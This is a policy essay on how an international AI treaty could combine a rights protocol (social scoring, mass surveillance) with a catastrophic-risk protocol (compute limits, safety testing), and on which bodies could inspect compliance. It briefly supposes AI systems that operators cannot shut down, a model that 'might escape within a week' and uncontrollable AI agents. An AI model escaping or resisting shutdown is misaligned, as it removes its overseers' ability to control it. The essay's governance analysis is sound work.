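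Villalobos and Maas therefore propose a separate, worldwide convention that would combine vague and detailed rules. Where governments already agree, the convention would contain specific obligations and a way to check compliance. It would leave more disputed matters to later protocols. They cite the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which set detailed rules for transport but left liability for later.

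Under their proposal, the convention itself would prohibit some highly advanced systems, such as those that could easily be misused on a wide scale. They see common ground in UN resolutions calling for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI that respects human rights. The resolutions are weak evidence, because a government can vote for trustworthy AI without giving up any particular system. The November vote on where to discuss AI suggests that there is less common ground than they hoped in 2024.

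Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, prefer a simpler convention that governments could sign quickly, with most institutions left to the protocols. They suggest nine possible protocols:

- three on benefits: access to AI tools, AI for global public goods, and a fair distribution of the gains
- four on risks: public safety, concentration of power, "super-persuasion", and military use
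- two on decisions: how to make legitimate choices about future AI, and how to involve the whole world in thinking about human-level or sentient AI

None of the nine protocols is a ban on social scoring or mass surveillance, although Cass-Beggs and colleagues include "hyper-surveillance" and "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in their chart of AI risks. The protocols on concentration of power and on persuasion come closest. The list is illustrative, so governments could add a rights protocol without changing the design.

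The public safety protocol would come first. It would sort AI systems into four tiers by their risk to the world. Systems with negligible risk would need no common rules, and those with manageable risk would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could develop systems in the third tier, and nobody could develop those in the fourth until adequate safety measures existed. A core group of states could adopt this protocol before it became universal. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that governments could negotiate on other subjects at the same time. Bans on particular uses of AI would still start later, because the safety protocol takes priority.

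### A convention with two protocols

An AI convention that covered both kinds of prohibition could be short. It would define shared terms, require parties to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and create a Conference of the Parties. The prohibitions would go in two separate protocols, one on rights and one on catastrophic risk, each with its own rules.

| | Rights protocol | Catastrophic-risk protocol |
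|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | Social scoring; mass surveillance | Training above a compute limit; releasing models that fail set safety tests; building systems that operators can't shut down |
| Entry into force | 20 ratifications | Ratification by the United States, China and enough others to cover 90% of frontier AI chips |
| Amendment | New bans bind only the states that ratify them | A two-thirds majority that includes the United States and China can tighten the compute limit for everyone |
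| Exit | None | Permitted after extraordinary events, at short notice |

The rights protocol can take effect with few members, but the catastrophic-risk protocol should take effect only once the countries where the main AI developers are based have joined, for the same reason that the Montreal Protocol took effect only once the main CFC-consuming countries had joined.

A state that leaves the ozone convention automatically leaves its protocols too. If negotiators of an AI treaty copied that clause, a government could escape a permanent ban on surveillance by leaving the parent treaty. To prevent this, they would have to provide that the rights protocol continues to bind a state after it leaves the convention.

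A ban on superhuman persuasion concerns both capability and use, so negotiators could put it in both protocols. If they put it in only one, a state that joined only the other might avoid the ban.

### Free choice, minimum numbers and compulsory acceptance

If states can choose freely between the protocols, more of them are likely to join at least one. China might accept the training limit and refuse the surveillance ban, while another government might do the opposite. But free choice removes the exchange that linking the two subjects was meant to create. The table shows how this affects two situations from the linkage model.

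| Rule | Two states that would each concede something to the other | A necessary state that wants the training limit but strongly opposes the surveillance ban |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Each accepts only the protocol it likes, and the exchange fails | Joins the catastrophic-risk protocol |
| At least one of the two | Same result | Same result |
| Both compulsory | Both states accept both protocols | Joins neither |

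Requiring states to accept a minimum number of protocols is useful only if there are more than two to choose from. With *n* protocols and a minimum of *m*, any two states must share at least 2*m* − *n*. The conventional weapons treaty began with three protocols and a minimum of two, so every pair of states shared at least one. It now has five protocols and the same minimum, so two states might share none. Under the nine-protocol plan, states would have to accept at least five to guarantee any overlap.

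Even then, the shared protocol might be an easy one. A government could meet a minimum by joining the protocols on access to AI tools and global public goods, without accepting any prohibition. The Council of Europe's revised European Social Charter limits this avoidance by requiring each state to accept at least six of nine core articles. An AI convention could list rights protocols and catastrophic-risk protocols separately and require each state to join at least one from each list. States would probably choose the mildest, such as children's safety and incident warnings, but they would have begun to accept obligations on both subjects.

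A variation on compulsory acceptance lets states ratify the protocols separately, but neither protocol takes effect until certain named states have ratified both. This assures each government that its partner can't accept a concession without making one in return, but any named state can still block both protocols.

Separate exit rules can undo the exchange later. If one state gave up mass surveillance in return for another's promise to limit training, it would object to staying bound after the other state withdrew. Negotiators could allow both to leave, but the first state's residents would then lose their protection because a foreign government had resumed training. That protection should not depend on the bargain, so it would be better to make the surveillance ban permanent, even at the loss of some leverage.

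Letting states choose which protocols to join is probably the best rule for these two prohibitions. Neither the United States nor China appears to want a binding surveillance ban enough to accept a training limit in return, so this rule would prevent few deals between them. Supporters of the rights protocol could offer other reasons to join. Villalobos and Maas suggest making access to markets or AI benefits depend on compliance, and states could offer the benefits in the first three of the nine protocols to governments that accepted the use bans. This would probably attract poorer countries more than the great powers.

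### Protocols that governments never conclude

The greatest risk of the two-step design is that governments sign the convention and stop there. Villalobos and Maas cite the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that needing a framework convention is already a sign of political deadlock, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases entered into force 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the first protocol to the Convention on Biological Diversity took ten. Governments adopted the liability protocol to the Basel Convention in 1999, but 25 years later it still lacked the 20 ratifications it needed.

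Even the ozone timetable could be too slow for frontier AI. The Montreal Protocol entered into force less than four years after countries adopted the Vienna Convention. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall roughly 60-fold in that time.

To prevent long delays, Villalobos and Maas would list the protocols in the convention and require states to negotiate them, perhaps by set dates. Such a duty can get states to negotiate, but it can't make them agree. By March, the chair of the expert group on autonomous weapons had said that the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline would realistically be missed (ThePrint). That deadline had no legal force, but a binding one might also have failed because states would have raised the same objections.

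Finishing both protocols before opening the convention for signature would be safer. The conventional weapons negotiators did this in 1980, adopting their first three protocols along with the treaty. But if the AI convention had to wait for both protocols, a dispute over police cameras could again delay a training limit. Negotiators could aim to open all three agreements on the same day, and agree in advance that the convention and the finished protocol would go ahead if the other protocol was not ready. The rights protocol would be more likely to miss that date in talks led by the United States and China, and the catastrophic-risk protocol in talks led by the Council of Europe.

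## Who could supervise a combined agreement

A convention with two protocols would need people to read reports, hear complaints, visit sites and keep the compute limit up to date. International bodies already do each kind of work, but none does all of it, and the UN's new AI bodies can't inspect anything.

### Seven tasks

| Task | Skills | Access | Secrecy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | Law, statistics | What states send | Low | Every year or two |
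| Hear complaints | Human rights law | Testimony and documents from both sides | Complainants may need anonymity | Months, or days if someone is in danger |
| Inspect sites | Engineering for chips; law and police practice for watch lists | Data centres, police databases | High | Hours to days |
| Evaluate models | Machine learning, biology, computer security | The model itself, with its safeguards off | Very high | Weeks, before release |
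| Interpret the text | International law | The facts of the dispute | Low | Months |
| Update thresholds | Machine learning, chip design | Test results and compute records | Moderate | Months, or days in an emergency |
| Respond to emergencies | Computer security, crisis management | A direct line to developers and governments | High at first | Hours |

The tasks differ as much in the secrecy they require as in the skills. A committee that hears complaints earns trust by publishing its reasons, while a laboratory that discovers how a model helps someone make a virus should tell very few people. One organisation could do both, but it would need different confidentiality rules for different staff.

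Inspection would take the most people. If the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips were all in data centres of 10,000 chips each, inspectors would have about 2,000 sites to check, plus any police databases.

### Human rights bodies

The UN Human Rights Committee has 18 part-time experts, who meet in Geneva for a few weeks at a time. They question governments about their reports and decide complaints from individuals against the more than 110 states that allow them. A decision often takes years, and the backlog in recent years has exceeded a thousand complaints. In urgent cases the Committee can ask a government to delay an irreversible step, such as an execution, while it considers a complaint. But it doesn't inspect sites, and its decisions and comments do not formally bind states.

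The Committee could interpret a ban on social scoring and hear from people with low scores, but it would not help when an AI model might escape within a week.

The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture shows that rights bodies can carry out inspections. Under the Council of Europe's *European Convention for the Prevention of Torture and Inhuman or Degrading Treatment*, each party must permit visits to any place where a public authority holds people. After notifying the government that it intends to visit, the committee can enter any such place and interview prisoners in private. In 2025 it made 22 visits to 20 countries and saw 182 places of detention, including 74 prisons and 69 police stations, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Council of Europe’s Committee for the prevention of torture (CPT)*. The Brussels Times' *New Council of Europe report calls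 for improving prison conditions* adds that this was a record, and that 14 of the visits were outside the regular cycle.

Similar visits to police data centres would need different staff, because a doctor who can recognise the marks of a beating may not be able to read a search log. But European states have already overcome the legal difficulty of getting a government to admit foreign inspectors to its police stations.

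In exceptional circumstances, a government may still object to a visit on grounds that include national defence and public safety, but it must then consult the committee at once about another arrangement. The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, which makes similar visits around the world, works under a stricter clause. A government may object only for urgent and compelling reasons that temporarily prevent the visit, and a declared state of emergency is not enough by itself. Even so, the subcommittee suspended a visit to Australia in 2022 after two state governments refused it entry to some sites.

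### Russia's departure

The European committee made 30 visits to Russia between 1998 and 2021, but the government allowed it to publish only four of the reports, according to the Council of Europe (2025). Without a government's consent, the committee's main sanction is a public statement, and it issued five about Russia.

The visits still did some good. OMCT's *Russian Federation*, from an international network of anti-torture groups, credits them with reducing overcrowding and getting heating installed. Confidential inspection can evidently improve conditions even under a repressive government, at least while it wants to stay in the system.

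Russia announced on 30 October 2025 that it was withdrawing from the Council of Europe's anti-torture convention. The convention kept Russia bound for another year, so the withdrawal took effect on 1 November 2026 (Wahl, 2025, *Russia Withdraws from Anti-Torture Convention*). The committee's president, Alan Mitchell, said its mandate to monitor Russian places of detention had ended (UA.News, *Russia withdrew from the Council of Europe Convention against Torture*).

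The notice period protected prisoners only in theory. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) had already complained in *Russia* (2025) that Moscow was not allowing monitoring visits. For inspectors, a rule that secures access is much more useful than one that keeps a state bound.

Russia said it was leaving because the Council of Europe had blocked its participation in the committee, according to *Putin Marks Another Break From International Norms*. That excuse is weak, since Russia had stopped admitting inspectors. Still, punishing a surveillance breach by suspending a state's vote is risky because it gives the state a presentable reason to leave.

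### Technical agencies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the chemical weapons ban. The table compares these agencies with the two rights committees. The agencies' figures are recent and rounded.

| | UN Human Rights Committee | European anti-torture committee | IAEA | OPCW |
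|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18 part-time experts | Up to one expert per party, plus a secretariat | About 2,500 staff | About 500 staff |
| Yearly budget | Part of the UN human rights office's | Part of the Council of Europe's | Over €400 million, more than a third of it for nuclear checks | Roughly €80 million |
| Yearly fieldwork | None | 22 country visits in 2025 | About 3,000 inspections and other visits | About 200 industrial inspections |
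| After a serious refusal | Public criticism | Public statement | Report to the UN Security Council | Loss of rights in the organisation; report to the UN |

IAEA inspectors routinely visit sites that states have declared. About 140 states have accepted an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit other sites, often with 24 hours' notice. If inspectors find a breach, the agency's director reports it to a board of 35 governments. The board can refer the state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

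North Korea tested this procedure in 1993 when it refused to let the IAEA see two sites that the agency suspected of holding nuclear waste, calling them military sites. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council within weeks, but the Council only called on North Korea to comply. The agency had established that something was wrong, but the governments that backed it did not agree to do more.

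The OPCW has a better rule for inspecting suspicious sites than the Scher draft, which requires consensus to start an inspection. An OPCW challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. The chemical weapons treaty also has rules for protecting secrets during inspections. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and turn off computers, but if it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' suspicion another way. These rules have not yet been tested on a host determined to resist them.

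The IAEA and the OPCW have both been drawn into political disputes. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attack, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with it. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The OPCW's members responded in 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

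An AI agency would also be an attractive target for spies. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities expelled four Russian intelligence officers they had caught beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. If an AI agency held the files of unreleased frontier models, those files would be much easier to steal than nerve agent.

Neither agency hears complaints from individuals. A chemist can send the OPCW a tip, but a person poisoned by their own government can't bring a case there. The OPCW's inspection rules suit limits on AI training, but a surveillance ban would need a separate procedure for victims to bring complaints.

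### What the AI bodies can do in December 2026

The Council of Europe's AI convention provides for a Conference of the Parties, which does not exist yet because only the EU has ratified it. Once the convention is in force, the conference could propose amendments, recommend interpretations and help settle disputes. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, its recommendations would not bind the parties. The conference would meet only if a majority of the parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers requested it. Each party would have two years to send its first report, so even if the convention took effect in April 2027, some reports might not arrive until spring 2029.

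National bodies would handle day-to-day supervision. The convention requires them to be independent and to have enough powers and expertise, but each state may use its existing regulators. That is sensible where regulators are strong, though it gives residents of countries with weak regulators almost no added protection.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel reviews existing research and publishes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. The panel may not cover military AI. The Secretary-General must find the panel's support staff "within existing resources", although states, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions if these are public.

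The panel could therefore tell governments that the compute needed for a dangerous ability had fallen tenfold, but it could not tell them to lower the limit. It also can't test models itself. In its preliminary report in July, the panel said the institutions that would independently assess capabilities and risks were "embryonic", according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. The panel also warned that many countries can't evaluate the most advanced systems on their own, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

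Giving the panel power to set limits might damage it. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists need freedom from political influence, while governments need assessments that take account of politics. If the panel's findings automatically changed what companies could train, governments would fight much harder over who sat on it. A safer arrangement would have the panel report the facts and a body of states vote on the limit.

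The Global Dialogue on AI Governance has even less authority. It meets for up to two days a year, and its co-chairs write a summary. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the May 2027 meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). They must hold talks between governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities. Their predecessors reported that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The General Assembly will begin reviewing its digital agenda in September 2027 and may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

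National AI security institutes have the skills that the UN bodies lack. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ people who test whether frontier models can help users build weapons, hack systems or cause similar harm. They have worked mainly through voluntary agreements with developers, so a company could often legally refuse to hand over an unreleased model. They also answer to their own governments, and China is not a member of the international network they founded in 2024. Beijing would not accept a finding by British and American testers as neutral. A treaty body could borrow staff from several institutes, including Chinese ones, and have mixed teams run each test.

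No body yet has a mandate to manage a worldwide AI emergency. The incident channel between the United States and China covers only those two countries, though they matter most. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said their talks could cover how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The IAEA offers a model for other countries. Governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and the agency now keeps an emergency centre on call 24 hours a day.

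### A ministry that refuses entry

Suppose an interior ministry runs a frontier model on 2,000 chips. The model reads private messages and lists people likely to organise protests. An engineer reports the programme, and two exiles complain that police questioned their relatives. The chip register shows a site that could exceed the Scher draft's training limit in about two weeks. When inspectors ask to visit, the ministry refuses them all, citing national security. Assume the treaty does not exempt such work.

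**One agency** could handle both the chips and the surveillance. The engineer's report, the complaints and the chip record would then go into one file, and one visit might settle both matters. But the ministry's security objection becomes more convincing, because it can truthfully say that if it lets in someone to check the chips, that person's colleagues will ask for its watch lists.

The governments on the agency's board then have to decide what to insist on. Those that care most about training would be tempted to offer a deal in which inspectors count the chips and drop the questions about protesters, and the ministry would gladly accept. The IAEA also has two missions, promoting nuclear energy and checking for weapons. The United States decided in 1974 to split its Atomic Energy Commission, partly because critics thought promoting reactors had made it a weak regulator of them.

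**Two bodies could work under one convention.** A technical inspectorate would check the chips, and a committee of independent experts would supervise the use bans. They would share a secretariat and a whistleblower office, which would send the engineer's report to both. The inspectorate would ask to see only the machine hall, and the ministry may cover every screen, so national security would be a poor reason to refuse. The committee would ask separately for the search logs, and could accept a visit by a national judge with the necessary clearance.

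If the ministry admits the inspectorate but not the committee, the training limit remains secure and the committee can publish the refusal. If the ministry refuses both, each body makes a separate finding under its own protocol, so a dispute over watch lists doesn't end the training limit.

Deciding what the two bodies may tell each other is difficult. They should share tips, entries in the chip register and the fact of a refusal. A chip inspector should not pass on anything they happen to see on a desk. That rule will sometimes protect a guilty ministry, but inspectors need it to get regular access to the chips.

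If a human rights treaty and a frontier AI treaty have separate, unconnected supervisors, the country may belong to only one treaty. If it never joined the human rights treaty, neither supervisor can ask about the protesters. If it joined both, the ministry can tell the chip inspectors that the site does ordinary police work and tell the rights committee that it is a military laboratory, and nobody will compare the two accounts. The supervisors might also interpret "AI system" differently, so that the model counts under one treaty but not the other.

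But this design has advantages. Each body can start as soon as its own members are ready, and the chip inspections continue even if the country leaves the rights treaty, as Russia left the anti-torture convention.

| | One agency | Two bodies, one convention | Two unconnected bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the engineer's report | The whole agency | Both bodies | Whichever body the engineer chose |
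| Effect of the surveillance dispute on chip checks | Likely to block them or be traded away for them | Limited, if the mandates stay separate | Little or none |
| Can the ministry tell two stories? | No | Not easily | Yes |
| Time to set up | Longest | Long, but one body can start first | Shortest |

Two bodies under one convention is the best of these designs if governments will accept a convention. If they won't, two separate bodies could still sign an agreement to share tips and records of refusals, which would remove the third design's worst weakness. A single agency would be convenient but has few other advantages.

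In all three, the ministry can keep its door shut. The treaty can at least make this more costly by combining the best clauses from existing treaties:

1. A state may delay an inspection on security grounds but may not refuse it.
2. It must explain the objection within 24 hours and offer another way to answer the inspectors' questions.
3. The objection lapses after seven days unless three-quarters of the other parties vote to uphold it.
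4. If the inspectors still can't get in, they may publish the refusal and presume that the missing evidence would have shown a breach.

Seven days would give a ministry time to delete a watch list, so its duty to preserve records should begin when the inspectors first ask. Seven days would also be enough to complete much of an illegal training run on 2,000 chips, so the limit for the technical inspectorate should be 24 hours, as in the Scher draft.

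Governments could weaken the rights committee by withholding money, which would attract less attention than denying it access. Under the UN's scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States owes 22% of the regular budget and China about 20%. If an AI convention used the same scale, more than two-fifths of the committee's funds would come from the two governments least likely to welcome a surveillance ban. Late payments have already reduced the meeting time of UN human rights committees. The parties could avoid this by paying several years of the committee's budget in advance into a fund that the inspectorate can't draw on.
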